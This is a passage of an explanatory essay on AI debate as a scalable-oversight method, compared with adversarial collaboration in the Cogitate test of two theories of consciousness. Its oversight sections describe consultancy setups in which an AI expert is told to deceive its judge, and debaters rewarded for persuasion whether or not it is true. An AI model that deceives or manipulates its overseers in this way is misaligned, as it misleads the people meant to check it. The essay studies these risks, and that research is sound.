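# Can AI debate settle scientific disputes that have no agreed answer?

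## AI debate, adversarial collaboration and the missing answer key

In AI debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge, who usually knows less than either system, picks one. AI safety researchers proposed it as a way for people to supervise systems that outperform them, a problem called scalable oversight. Their experiments have mostly used questions whose answers they already knew, so that they could count how often the judge was right.

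Open scientific disputes have no answer key. Scientists approach some of them through adversarial collaboration, in which supporters of rival theories design a study together and fix their predictions, and what each result would mean, before anyone sees the data. Supporters of two leading theories of consciousness recently completed one and still disagree. Past collaborations like this are probably the closest available evidence of how an AI debate about an open scientific question would go.

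### The debate game

The proposal comes from Irving, Christiano and Amodei, in *AI safety via debate* (2018), written at OpenAI. They started from a difficulty with training. People can teach an AI system a task by demonstrating it, and where they cannot do the task themselves they can often still rate the system's attempts. Neither method works once the flaw in an answer is too subtle for the rater to see. So they suggested training a second system to point out the flaw, letting the first one reply, and carrying on until the remaining disagreement is small enough for a person to judge. The game runs as follows:

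1. Both agents see a question.
2. Each agent states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The agents take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, under an instruction such as choosing whoever said the most useful true thing.
5. One agent's win is the other's loss, and training pushes each agent to win as often as it can.

Their example is a holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The exchange stops when one side no longer expects another statement to change the judge's mind. Nobody has listed every consideration for and against the two places. The full case would be an enormous tree of points and counterpoints, and the judge has seen a single path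 through it. If both agents always choose their strongest move, though, that path is evidence of how the whole tree would come out, much as an amateur can learn which of two Go professionals is probably stronger by watching one game and counting the score. (For an idealised judge and perfect play, the three also proved that debate can settle far harder questions than the judge could check alone.)

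All of this depends on the claim that, in such a game, lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues treated this as an empirical claim that might hold in some settings and fail in others. In their example, Alice and Bob can see a photograph of a cat, but the judge cannot, and Bob has to maintain that it shows a dog. Alice says that a small rectangle contains the cat's green eye. Bob says the green is a blade of grass, and Alice replies that grass would also show green at the rectangle's top or bottom edge. Each lie commits Bob to further lies about the surroundings, until the two disagree about a single pixel, which Alice may reveal. The claim about that pixel is a checkable end point, meaning that the judge can verify it without trusting either debater. The three researchers had played this game only informally, and found lying extremely difficult. They also noted that debate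 is useless for settling whether a coin landed heads or tails if nobody ever shows the coin.

In this original version, the agents pick their own answers and nobody has to lie. The fixed roles of honest debater and liar come from the experiments. When Irving and colleagues had programs argue over which handwritten digit an image showed, they made one player honest and the other a liar. They reasoned that if an honest player beats every liar, an agent trained to play well would end up honest. Later work mostly kept the assigned sides. At a 2023 workshop, an audience member asked why AI systems should not do something closer to peer review, where people argue for what they believe. Bowman, in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* (2023), replied that nobody should assume a model chooses the side its evidence best supports, and compared the situation to a criminal trial, where everyone's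 motives are somewhat suspect.

### Consultancy and the use of known answers

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) specifies the debate game in enough detail for others to run it. Most of the debaters were people, many of them from New York University's debate team, standing in for AI systems more skilled than those of the time. The debaters had read a science fiction story, and a judge who had not read it had to choose between two answers to a hard question about it.

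The judge begins by writing down a probability for each answer. Both debaters then submit opening statements without seeing each other's, and after that the judge and the two debaters take turns. A turn holds at most 750 characters, of which 250 may be quotation from the story, and the software highlights genuine quotations so that the judge can rely on them. After every round the judge updates the probabilities and either stops or pays a small penalty to continue. The judge's final score is

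score = log₂ *p* − 0.05 *t*

where *p* is the probability the judge ends up giving to the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge asked for another round. A judge who puts 90% on the right answer after two extra rounds scores about −0.25. Putting 90% on the wrong one costs far more, about −3.4, and stopping at once on 50–50 scores −1. Under this rule judges do best on average by reporting what they really believe. Each debater's score is log₂ of the probability the judge gives to that debater's own side, so a debater gains only by moving the judge.

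Michael and colleagues introduced a comparison called consultancy to test whether having an opponent makes any difference. A single expert, the consultant, argues for an assigned answer, which is correct half the time, and the judge questions the consultant. The length limits are doubled so that the judge reads as much per round as in a debate. Consultancy is a deliberately bad version of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common method of training a model on people's ratings of its output. Raters who cannot tell true answers from false ones will reward a model for sounding truthful. Consultancy makes that failure explicit because the consultant is told to deceive the judge whenever the assigned answer is wrong.

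Consultancy is also fairly ordinary. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that anyone deciding whether to accept a single model's answer is in the same position as the judge in a consultancy. But *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) concedes that consultancy is an easy baseline to beat, because the expert argues for the wrong answer half the time. Open consultancy, where the expert chooses which answer to defend, is a fairer comparison.

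These designs all depend on ground truth, an answer accepted as correct independently of the debate. It supplies the *p* in the judge's score and lets experimenters conclude that debate beat consultancy. It also let Michael and colleagues show judges the right answer after each session so that the judges could improve. But debate is meant for questions nobody can answer yet. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, one of the researchers on that study described the aim as doing better "on things where we don't even know what it means" to do better. Researchers usually work around this with sandwiching, in which they give the debaters knowledge that a non-expert judge lacks and see whether debate lifts the judge to an expert's level. Hiding a story from the judge is an easy way to create that gap in knowledge. Irving and colleagues had already described this substitution as replacing "thinks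 better" with "knows more".

Experimenters have continued to use an answer key since then. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) records judges' beliefs before the debate to separate its effect from what they already knew, but it still scores them on accuracy. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) focuses on training and tests whether debate helps a weak judge tell if a stronger model's answer is correct. Bowman's plan for doing without a key was to train judges on many subjects with checkable answers, then move them to a much harder and stranger one. Bowman called it "a big open question" whether the skill would carry over.

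### Adversarial collaboration

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman gave adversarial collaboration its name. In *Adversarial Collaboration*, a lecture for the website Edge, he traced the idea to an argument with his wife and colleague Anne Treisman about the role of attention in a visual effect. He would design an experiment and get her to agree that a certain result would contradict her theory. The result would come in as he expected, and within minutes she would explain why it fitted her theory after all. He did the same when she tested his theory. He called this the "15 IQ point benefit" of knowing the result. Before an experiment, the small amendment that would rescue a theory is hard to find, so people concede the point provisionally. Afterwards they can find it much more easily by working backwards from the result.

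Gary Latham and Miriam Erez used the method before Kahneman did. In 1988 they published joint experiments, mediated by Edwin Locke, on whether people work harder towards goals they helped to set. According to a retrospective from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP), Erez thought participation mattered, Latham thought it made little difference, and both had evidence from earlier studies. Kahneman did not know of their work when he wrote his own protocol.

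*Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) contains the most commonly cited rules for adversarial collaboration. Two scholars who disagree ask a trusted colleague to act as arbiter if their differences are deep. Before the first study, each side names results that would change its mind, at least to some extent, and says how it would interpret unexpected results. The arbiter writes this down because people later misremember it. Both sides accept in advance that the first study will be inconclusive, and each may then propose one more. The arbiter controls the data, settles disputes along the way, and may publish with one side alone if the other stops cooperating. Everyone signs the final article, which includes separate discussions of limited length if they still disagree.

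They still disagreed. The dispute concerned Linda, a fictional woman with a history of activism. People tend to judge it more likely that she is a feminist bank teller than that she is a bank teller, though it cannot be. Ralph Hertwig suspected that many people estimating numbers of women like Linda read "bank tellers and active feminists" as both groups added together, and predicted that the wording "and are" would eliminate the error. Kahneman predicted it would not. In the first experiment, the error persisted with Linda under both wordings. Hertwig then removed an unrelated item from the questionnaire, and the error disappeared, but only with the "and are" wording. When Kahneman added several such items, the error returned. None of the three had foreseen this pattern, and the two adversaries explained it differently in print.

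Mellers and colleagues still counted the project a success because it had produced surprising results and new hypotheses to test, and both men had accepted limits to their claims. Kahneman later added that theorists choose experiments that are likely to favour them, often without noticing, while an adversary pushes for ones that could embarrass them. His argument is sensible and draws on long experience of the method, but there is little evidence that adversarial collaboration improves science in general. The survey *Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2026) calls its promise "almost entirely theoretical".

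By the time of Kahneman's lecture, the Templeton Foundation was spending $20 million on five large collaborations about consciousness. The theorists had to promise to take unwelcome results seriously, though he predicted that they would break that promise. Neutral laboratories collected the data. The first collaboration to report, Cogitate, set out its plan in Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023), *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace*. Its members also used preregistration, a dated public record of predictions, methods and pass or fail criteria made before anyone analyses the data.

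### How the two procedures correspond

The debaters in an AI debate correspond to the theorists. Each knows more than their audience and has a reason to catch the other's mistakes. The judge has no single counterpart. In Cogitate, a theory-neutral consortium helped design the tests, ran them and analysed the data. The agreed criteria determined what counted as a pass, and readers of the published article made up their own minds about the theories. In an AI debate, one judge has to do most of this in a single sitting, usually with much less expertise than a neuroscience laboratory.

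Theorists also believe what they argue, which makes them stubborn but gives their concessions weight. Hertwig had wanted the ambiguity of "and" to be the main cause of the error, so readers learned something when he accepted that it was only one cause. An AI debater that has been told which side to take gives up no view of its own by conceding, and its persistence doesn't show that the evidence supports its side. Assigning sides does have one practical advantage, which is that the same two models can swap sides and argue the question again. McQueen and Müller (2026) ask human scholars for something similar in *Theoretical adversarial collaboration*. Their template requires the critic of a theory to first build the strongest version of it, while its advocate supervises.

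The larger difference is that theorists can collect new evidence. Hertwig and Kahneman each answered an unwelcome result with a new experiment. The debaters in the story experiments could only quote from an existing text. Bowman would let debaters cite scientific papers or supply code for the judge to run, but they still couldn't obtain a new brain scan. When the existing evidence fits both theories, more argument may show the judge exactly where the theories disagree without giving any reason to prefer one.

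*Automated Adversarial Collaboration for Advancing Theory Building in the Cognitive Sciences* (Chandramouli, Kachergis and Jagadish, 2026) describes a system that falls between AI debate and adversarial collaboration. AI agents take the place of rival theorists, turn their theories into working models and propose experiments on which the models disagree. The system runs the experiment it expects to be most informative and updates its estimate of how likely each theory is. The agents then criticise one another and revise. The researchers tested the system on three theories of how people sort objects into categories, using data simulated from one theory at a time. With clean data, it always identified the right theory. When the data came from a theory based on rules and exceptions, it failed if more than a tenth of the simulated responses were random. The researchers could detect this failure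 because, again, they already knew the right answer.

### Two theories of consciousness

Consciousness research is a hard field in which to try these methods. Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth (2025), in *Consciousness science*, cite one review that counted more than 200 approaches to explaining consciousness, and another that found only 7% of experiments in the field tested more than one theory. Cogitate compared two of the most prominent theories.

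Global neuronal workspace theory (GNWT) starts from the observation that the brain processes much information unconsciously, in many parallel local circuits. According to the theory, information becomes conscious when a network of distant regions broadcasts it across the brain. The prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, plays a leading role. The broadcast begins with ignition, a sudden burst of activity roughly a quarter of a second after a picture appears. The theory's supporters think of ignition as an update. While the picture stays the same there is nothing to update, so the activity can die down while the brain still holds the content. When the picture disappears, they expect a second, brief ignition.

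Integrated information theory (IIT) starts from experience. Its supporters list five properties they believe every experience has (each is unified, for instance, and each is specific) and ask what a physical system would need to have them too. Their answer is a cause-effect structure, the complete pattern of how a system's parts affect one another. A quantity called phi measures how far that structure resists division into separate parts. On this theory the experience is identical to the structure, so its physical basis has to last as long as the experience does. Supporters place that basis mainly in the posterior cortex, towards the back of the head.

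Suppose a volunteer looks at a face for a second and a half. Supporters of GNWT expect activity in the prefrontal cortex to carry information about the face in short bursts, when it appears and when it disappears. Supporters of IIT expect activity at the back of the brain to carry that information the whole time. A scanner can tell these patterns apart, but both predictions depend on a claim about location that isn't part of the theory's core. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* that theorists can respond to a bad result by changing the proposed location and keeping the mathematical or computational core. The claim about location is an auxiliary assumption, which a theory needs before anyone can test it but which its supporters can drop while keeping the theory.

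Both theories may also be wrong. Highfield (2026), in *Are grand theories of consciousness a load of cobblers?*, reports that two senior researchers, Melvyn Goodale and Adrian Owen, have argued in *Neuron* that the grand theories have not proved their worth. In a debate with two assigned sides, nobody would argue that view. The 2018 proposal did let an agent argue that a question is too hard to answer, and Bowman would let a judge stay at 50–50 when neither case is complete. A debate on consciousness would probably need at least one of those options.

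Suppose two AI systems debate, one arguing for GNWT and the other for IIT, and the judge ends up giving one theory a 70% probability. Each debater's reward is easy to calculate because it depends only on what the judge believes, but the judge can't be scored because nobody knows whether to score the 70% or the 30%. The debaters still have an incentive to persuade, with no check on whether they persuaded the judge of the truth. McQueen and Müller avoid this problem by defining success differently. Their collaborations succeed when an advocate admits that a theory needs revising, or when a critic admits that a new and non-obvious argument has met an objection. A debate could aim for that too, but if it produces a probability instead, someone has to explain how much weight to give a number that nobody can check.

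## What happened when two theories of consciousness were tested together

The people who planned Cogitate wanted a result that both camps would have to accept. At the outset, Quanta Magazine's *Neuroscience Readies for a Showdown Over Consciousness Ideas* (2019) reported that rivals would publish in advance how an experiment could tell their theories apart, and would then respect the outcome. Seven years after the first meeting, the consortium could say fairly precisely which predictions had failed, but it declined to say which theory was better.

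### Planning the contest

Quanta Magazine's *What a Contest of Consciousness Theories Really Proved* (2023) traces the project to Dawid Potgieter of the Templeton World Charity Foundation, who was astonished that so many theories of consciousness were still under consideration. Christof Koch, a neuroscientist and supporter of IIT, suggested a head-to-head contest. In March 2018 they hosted a weekend workshop for 14 people at the Allen Institute in Seattle. The participants included Stanislas Dehaene, the chief architect of GNWT; Giulio Tononi, who developed IIT; the philosopher David Chalmers; and Hakwan Lau, who champions higher-order theories. On these theories, a mental state becomes conscious when the brain represents that state to itself.

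Three psychologists at the workshop, Liad Mudrik, Lucia Melloni and Michael Pitts, had already challenged theories of consciousness. Pitts remembers Tononi proposing that they lead the project. Over the next nine months, the theorists worked with them on new predictions. Before collecting any data, the team learned that it could not test GNWT against higher-order theories, because it never found predictions that would separate them. Lau's theory therefore went to a different collaboration.

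The project also needed a design that both theorists would accept. This was a concern because Mudrik's student Itay Yaron had surveyed more than 400 published experiments on consciousness and could largely predict which theory a study would support from its design alone. Studies in which people reported what they saw often found activity at the front of the brain, but critics said the activity might come from the reporting. Studies without reports pointed to the back of the brain, and other critics faulted those.

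The group agreed on two experiments. In one, volunteers look at images that nobody could miss. In the other, they play a video game and notice only some of the images that appear in the background. Quanta Magazine reports that Tononi was particularly keen on the visible images, while Dehaene preferred the game because it gives a sharper contrast between conscious and unconscious states. The results published in 2025 come from the design that Tononi favoured.

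Six laboratories with no commitment to either theory agreed to collect the data, and Ferrante and colleagues say they kept the theories' supporters away from both the recordings and the analysis. Most of the team was theory-neutral, but the separation wasn't quite complete. Ferrante and colleagues list Melanie Boly as both a proponent of IIT and the principal investigator at Wisconsin, one of the sites that recorded from electrodes, though other researchers collected the data there. Boly and Theofanis Panagiotaropoulos also advised on methods and later worked on the adversaries' replies. This probably made little difference, since the criteria were fixed and other people ran the analyses.

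### The experiment

Volunteers watched faces, objects, letters and "false fonts" (meaningless symbols that resemble letters) appear one at a time at the centre of a screen. Each category had 20 examples, which could face forwards, left or right, and each image stayed up for 0.5, 1.0 or 1.5 seconds. Before each block of trials, the volunteers learned two targets, such as a particular face and a particular object, then pressed a button whenever either appeared.

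In a block like that, the other faces and objects were relevant to the task even though they needed no response, and the letters and false fonts were irrelevant. Other blocks reversed these roles, so the researchers could compare brain activity for the same picture when it was relevant and when it was not. Orientation and duration never mattered to the task. In a separate experiment that included a surprise memory test, the team confirmed that people consciously saw the irrelevant images too.

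The study had 256 participants and used three methods:

- Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), with 120 people. The scanner tracks blood flow. It locates activity well but is too slow to time it precisely.
- Magnetoencephalography (MEG), with 102 people. Sensors outside the head follow activity to the millisecond but locate it less accurately.
- Intracranial electrodes, with 34 people. These were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. The recordings are precise in both place and time, but only where a patient happens to have an electrode.

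Melloni and colleagues had planned for fifty electrode patients, but such patients are rare and the pandemic made the work harder. In the fMRI and MEG work, the team used a third of the usable data to tune its analyses, fixed the methods in an amended preregistration, and then reported results only from the remaining people, 73 for fMRI and 65 for MEG. It had too few electrode patients to split their data in this way. Much of the evidence about timing comes from the electrodes, so that evidence lacks one of the study's main safeguards.

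Every image was easy to see, so nobody could blame a failed prediction on a faint stimulus. But the experiment had no unseen images for comparison, so the activity might reflect the processing of a picture rather than the experience of it. Ferrante and colleagues answer that they wanted to test whether the mechanisms each theory requires were present during an experience that had certainly happened, not to discover the neural basis of consciousness. This is a fair defence of counting failed predictions against a theory, but a much weaker defence of counting successful ones in its favour, because the predicted activity could be there for other reasons.

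### The predictions and how they could fail

Melloni and colleagues had listed five points on which the theories differ. The visible-image experiment focused on three questions, and the preregistration set out which results would count against each theory.

| Question | Theory | Predicted result | What would count against the theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is the content? | IIT | Posterior cortex carries the most information about the image, and prefrontal signals add nothing to it | Category or orientation is missing from posterior cortex, or prefrontal signals add information |
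| | GNWT | Prefrontal cortex carries both the category and the orientation of the image, whatever the task | Category or orientation is missing from prefrontal cortex |
| How does the brain maintain it? | IIT | Posterior activity, and the information in it, lasts as long as the image | No sustained, content-specific activity that tracks duration |
| | GNWT | Prefrontal cortex responds briefly, 0.3–0.5 seconds after the image appears and again after it disappears | No such response at both moments |
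| Which areas work together? | IIT | Areas that respond to faces or objects stay synchronised with early visual cortex | No sustained synchrony |
| | GNWT | The same areas synchronise briefly with prefrontal cortex | No synchrony at about 0.3–0.5 seconds |

The criteria were lenient in that a theory did not have to succeed with every kind of image. If the team could decode the orientation of faces, for instance, it did not also have to decode the orientation of objects. The sides also agreed that some tests counted for more than others. The question about content mattered little to supporters of IIT, because their theory concerns information as it exists for the system itself rather than what an outside observer can read from it.

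GNWT's supporters had not always firmly predicted the second burst of activity. In one passage of the protocol, Melloni and colleagues wrote that ignition would occur after an image appeared and "possibly also during stimulus offset". In another, they expected ignition at offset only if the person consciously detected that the image had gone. The final preregistration nevertheless made a response at both onset and offset the test of the theory.

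### Category and orientation in the prefrontal cortex

The researchers used a method called decoding to find out what information a brain area holds. They trained a program to tell faces from objects using recordings from that area, then tested it on new recordings. If the program does better than chance, the area carries information about the image's category. The team trained the program on trials where the images were irrelevant to the task and tested it on trials where they were relevant, then did the reverse, so that it could not succeed just by picking up activity related to the task.

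Ferrante and colleagues used electrode recordings to decode whether an image showed a face or an object, which guessing would get right half the time. Accuracy was more than 95% from posterior cortex, for roughly as long as the image lasted, and about 70% from prefrontal cortex, for 0.2 to 0.4 seconds. With fMRI, the figures were about 75% and 60%. The prefrontal cortex therefore carried the category briefly, as GNWT's supporters had predicted, even when the category was irrelevant to the task.

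The orientation results were worse for GNWT. There were three possible orientations, so chance was 33%. The team decoded a face's orientation from posterior cortex with about 95% accuracy using electrodes and 75% using MEG. It could not decode orientation from prefrontal cortex with electrodes or fMRI. MEG reached 35% there, barely above chance, and that signal may have leaked from posterior areas.

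Failing to find something is weak evidence that it isn't there, so the team also calculated Bayes factors. A Bayes factor is how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another. The electrode data were 5 to 9 times more probable if the prefrontal cortex held no information about face orientation than if it did. In the fMRI data, 34% to 55% of the small volumes of prefrontal tissue that the scanner measured gave at least substantial support for absence, 1% to 9% supported presence, and the rest were inconclusive. These results are good evidence of a gap in what the prefrontal cortex represents, but they don't show that information about orientation is absent everywhere in it.

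The researchers then found that adding prefrontal signals did not improve a decoder that already had the posterior ones. In electrode recordings of responses to faces and objects, the Bayes factor against any improvement was about 19,400, far larger than any in the orientation analysis. This is the strongest statistical result in the paper, but it does not help decide between the theories. GNWT holds that the prefrontal cortex broadcasts information without adding to it, so its supporters also expected no improvement.

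### Sustained activity and the missing second burst

The electrodes gave the clearest test of timing. Of 657 electrodes in posterior cortex, 25 recorded activity that lasted as long as the image did. Twelve responded to any kind of image and lay mostly in early visual areas. The other 13 responded to particular categories, usually faces, and lay in the ventral temporal cortex, on the underside of the brain. IIT's prediction held, but only in a small share of the electrodes. Of the 53 that responded selectively to faces, only eight recorded activity throughout, and most of the others recorded a response only when the face appeared.

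The team also compared patterns of activity across many electrodes to see whether the content itself persisted. Information distinguishing faces from objects lasted in posterior cortex, as did information identifying individual objects. Information about face orientation was weak in this analysis and faded after half a second, although the volunteers were still looking at a turned face. IIT passed this test because the lenient rule required sustained information about only one feature, and it would have failed if the agreement had required every feature.

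GNWT did fail, because none of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the predicted response both when an image appeared and when it disappeared. The electrodes could pick up the images, since 123 of them recorded a response when an image appeared. The analysis could also detect the predicted pattern, since it found ten electrodes in visual areas with responses at both moments. An exploratory search with looser timing assumptions found one prefrontal electrode with two bursts, but they came about 0.15 seconds after the image appeared and disappeared, earlier than predicted.

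MEG was less helpful. An analysis of fast (gamma-band) rhythms supported neither theory. Slower rhythms did show a double response in the anterior cingulate cortex, and GNWT's supporters include cingulate areas in the workspace. But the result depended on the analysis settings and may also have come from signal leaking from other parts of the brain. Ferrante and colleagues regard the missing offset response as the most serious problem for GNWT. When a blank screen replaces the picture, the person's experience clearly changes, and the workspace should have registered that change.

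### Connections between areas

Both camps had agreed that the connectivity test was critical. The preregistered measure, pairwise phase consistency (PPC), tells whether rhythms in two brain areas keep the same timing relative to each other from trial to trial. For *N* trials,

PPC = [2 / *N*(*N* − 1)] × Σ cos(θⱼ − θₖ)

where θⱼ is the gap in phase between the two areas on trial *j*, and the sum runs over every pair of trials. If the gap is identical on every trial, each cosine is 1 and so is the PPC. If it varies at random, the cosines cancel out and the PPC is close to zero.

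The synchrony results did not match either theory's predictions. IIT had predicted gamma-band synchrony between category-selective areas and early visual cortex for as long as the experience lasted. The electrodes showed only brief, low-frequency synchrony between these areas, and the direct response to the image accounted for most of it. GNWT had predicted content-specific synchrony between category-selective areas and the prefrontal cortex during a specified period, but the team found none in that period. The MEG data gave no better support to either theory.

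"Failed" overstates the electrode evidence against IIT. Only 12 electrodes were in early visual cortex, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex, and the Bayes factors for the absence of the predicted synchrony went as low as 1.15, which is hardly evidence. The MEG evidence was stronger, with Bayes factors all above 3. Ferrante and colleagues call the missing synchrony the most direct challenge to IIT, but that finding depends partly on a region where they had very little data.

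Because phase is hard to estimate from noisy recordings, they then tried an exploratory measure called dynamic functional connectivity. It tests whether the strength of the signals in two areas rises and falls together, after removing the direct response to the image. In the electrode data, this measure did show links between the prefrontal cortex and both face-selective and object-selective areas, in the gamma band and at the time GNWT predicted. It also showed links between object-selective areas and early visual cortex, but these didn't last, and links for faces were scarce. An fMRI analysis that pooled the task conditions found connections from a face-selective area to both early visual cortex and part of the frontal cortex. This is consistent with both theories, but fMRI is too slow to show whether a connection is brief or sustained.

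The exploratory result favours GNWT, and the reason for trying a different measure is sensible. But the agreed measure had supported neither side, and trying a second one gives a prediction another chance to succeed. The result is a good reason to preregister the new measure next time. The paper separates the agreed and exploratory results in its results section, but its abstract lists content-specific synchronisation among the findings without making that distinction, so a judge who read only the abstract would miss it.

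### Three voices and no verdict

In their protocol, Melloni and colleagues had hoped to produce "decisive evidence in favor or against the two theories". The published article instead has a discussion in three parts. The consortium first explains what the results mean under the agreed criteria, and then supporters of each theory give their own reading. This format follows the advice of Mellers and colleagues for adversaries who still disagree at the end.

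The consortium followed the philosopher Imre Lakatos in treating failed predictions as more informative than successful ones, so its part of the discussion mostly lists problems. IIT's supporters have to explain the missing synchrony and why the orientation information faded. GNWT's supporters have to explain the missing offset response and say whether the prefrontal cortex broadcasts everything in an experience or only some of it, such as abstract categories.

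Ferrante and colleagues then decline to give a verdict and instead "invite readers to weigh the evidence themselves". One reason is that people filter evidence through what they already believe. The other is that the team had criteria for each prediction but no formal method for combining results across analyses and kinds of recording, and they say the field urgently needs one. It was arguably too early for a verdict anyway, because the protocol called for judging the theories on both experiments together.

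Researchers with new data and years to think could say whether a particular prediction had failed, but they would not say which theory the failures favoured, and they were probably right not to. An AI judge that turns the same paper into a probability has to invent its own way of combining the evidence.

### The announcement and the pseudoscience dispute

The team had already presented its results in New York on 23 June 2023, at an event with rock music and a rap about consciousness. A screen showed a chart of the three tests, with successes in green and failures in red. IIT had more green, and Quanta Magazine reports that the audience responded as though it had won, but the project's leaders insisted that there was no winner. Counting colours is a poor way to pick one because it treats all the tests as equal, and IIT gained some of its advantage on the question about content, where failure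 would have counted little against it.

Boly told the audience that the results supported IIT's claim that posterior areas are sufficient for consciousness. The results can't show that, because the participants' prefrontal cortices were active too. The philosopher Ned Block pointed out that other theories also place consciousness at the back of the brain, so evidence for that location doesn't specifically support IIT. Dehaene conceded nothing either, and later complained that IIT had faced easier tests. Both camps offered explanations for their failed predictions, including sparse electrode coverage and participants' minds wandering.

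Koch conceded his 25-year-old bet with Chalmers that science would have found the neural basis of consciousness by then, but he still called the event "a victory for science". Quanta's writer thought it "a qualified one". Olivia Carter, a past president of the association that hosted the announcement, doubted that anyone could meaningfully compare the two theories, since IIT concerns the content of experience while GNWT is more about attention and working memory. The philosopher Jakob Hohwy was more hopeful, arguing that the field still disagrees about what consciousness is and will find out through collaborations of this kind.

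In September 2023, more than 100 researchers signed an open letter that called IIT pseudoscience. They objected to press coverage that presented IIT as a leading and well-tested theory, and argued that Cogitate had tested predictions with little connection to its core ideas. Chalmers agreed that IIT had many problems but thought the label was out of all proportion. The critics, including Lau from the 2018 workshop, made their case again in a 2025 journal comment, *What makes a theory of consciousness unscientific?* Tononi and other supporters of IIT replied that the dispute was really between two paradigms, one starting from experience and the other from what the brain computes.

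The critics were right that the study did not test IIT's mathematics, as Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge. But Ferrante and colleagues say the same about GNWT's computational core, and the letter did not call GNWT pseudoscience. If testing only where a theory places consciousness in the brain is a problem, it is a problem for both theories. The charge of pseudoscience against IIT has to depend on something else, such as whether anyone could ever test its mathematics.

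### Publication and the case against grand theories

*Nature* published the study on 30 April 2025, after nearly two years and several rounds of peer review. The results changed little about the standing of the theories. In Monash Lens' *How does consciousness work?*, the philosopher Tim Bayne reported that the contest had no winner. The funder had aimed to make progress by reducing the number of theories, as stated in Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Accelerating Research on Consciousness*, but the number did not change. *Methodological issues in consciousness research* (2025) argues that the approach is unlikely to do much better. There are more than two dozen theories, each collaboration tests only a few, and the work costs millions and takes years. Theorists can also revise their theories when the results come in, as scientists normally do.

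Goodale and Owen, who think grand theories of consciousness have not proved useful enough, argued the point much more forcefully in their *Neuron* paper of October 2026. Highfield quotes their complaint that such theories are often "too vague, too flexible, or too metaphysical to fail decisively". They say supporters rename negative findings "implementation problems" and contradictory data "boundary conditions". One of their examples is Cogitate, which challenged predictions of both theories but left the theories largely intact.

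Goodale and Owen would rather have careful experiments that start from practical questions, and their model is Owen's own work. Twenty years ago, his team put a patient in a vegetative state into a scanner and asked her to imagine playing tennis, and her brain responded just as healthy volunteers' brains did. Later studies found that some patients could answer yes or no in this way. No grand theory had predicted this. Goodale and Owen also signed the 2025 comment against IIT, so they were not neutral, but their account of what happened after Cogitate is accurate.

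Their alternative is less convincing. The tennis study showed that a particular patient was aware, but it did not explain what makes any brain aware, as the theories are meant to do. Cogitate also made the theories easier to prove wrong. Before it, there was no public record of GNWT's supporters accepting an offset response in the prefrontal cortex as a test. Highfield reports that the neuroscientist Anil Seth similarly defended the exercise because it had brought the theories into sharper focus.

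Two other responses in 2026 put the blame elsewhere. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* argues that the more important lesson is about the measurements. Several theories share the prediction about the prefrontal cortex, for example, so no result there could have singled out GNWT. In The Transmitter's *Revisiting the neural correlates of consciousness*, Francis Fallon and Pitts, both members of the consortium, trace the field's impasse to the belief that experience is a continuous stream. Cogitate's timing test relied on something close to that belief, since the protocol assumed that volunteers would experience an image for as long as it was on the screen. The adversaries shared this assumption and had little reason to challenge it, and two AI debaters arguing for the two theories probably wouldn't challenge it either.

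### The other collaborations

Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Our Structured Adversarial Collaboration Projects* describes the $30 million initiative that funds the collaborations. By September 2025, Cogitate was the only collaboration with published results, according to *Methodological issues in consciousness research*. No main results from the others seem to have appeared by early December 2026.

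The results of Cogitate's own video-game experiment are also still to come, although in 2023 its members expected them in 2024. According to Templeton World Charity Foundation's *COGITATE* (2025), players collect falling objects while faces and other images appear behind them, and the researchers compare brain activity for images that the players noticed and images that they missed. This should answer the objection that the visible-image experiment had no unseen images for comparison. The game can also test predictions that the other experiment could not. GNWT's supporters expect a busy prefrontal cortex to make people miss the next image, while IIT's supporters expect that activity in posterior areas determines whether they see it.

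Lau and Block lead the collaboration on higher-order theories and their first-order rivals, which place consciousness in the brain's sensory areas. Another group is testing GNWT and IIT in animals. The INTREPID consortium compares IIT with neurorepresentationalism and active inference, which both treat perception as the brain's predictions about the world. Active inference also holds that what we see changes only when we actively look or attend. Some of INTREPID's tests concern claims more distinctive of IIT than the claim that consciousness is located at the back of the brain. According to SILS-UvA's *Grant pits major theories of consciousness against each other* (2022), one experiment tests whether neurons that are not firing can contribute to an experience. IIT predicts that they can, and the other two theories do not. *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across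 the blind spot* describes another experiment, which tests whether differences in the brain's wiring distort the space a person sees even where there is no neural activity.

INTREPID's members have also prepared for the problem that kept Cogitate from reaching a verdict. They recorded how confident each theorist was in each prediction and plan to combine all the experiments in a single Bayesian analysis that gives a numerical result for each theory. In *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, Robinson, Corcoran and colleagues (2025) reported that they were collecting data for their part of the project and asked readers not to judge the outcome until every experiment was finished.

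## Sorting the dispute: what could a judge check?

Before two AI systems debate a result like Cogitate's, someone has to work out which claim the debate would end on and whether a judge could check it. The theoretical case for debate rests on a proof that, under ideal conditions, a judge can decide the debate by checking one small claim. Disputes about consciousness meet few of those conditions, though some parts of these disputes come close.

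### How one small claim can settle a large question

Irving and colleagues based their proof on complexity theory, which sorts problems by how much time or memory a computer needs to solve them. They replaced the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as the square or the cube. Such a program can answer only fairly easy questions by itself. An adviser helps it answer harder ones, because checking a proposed solution, such as a completed sudoku, is often easier than finding one. An opponent who can reply to the adviser helps further, and so does each extra round.

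In symbols, the answer to a question *q* is yes if

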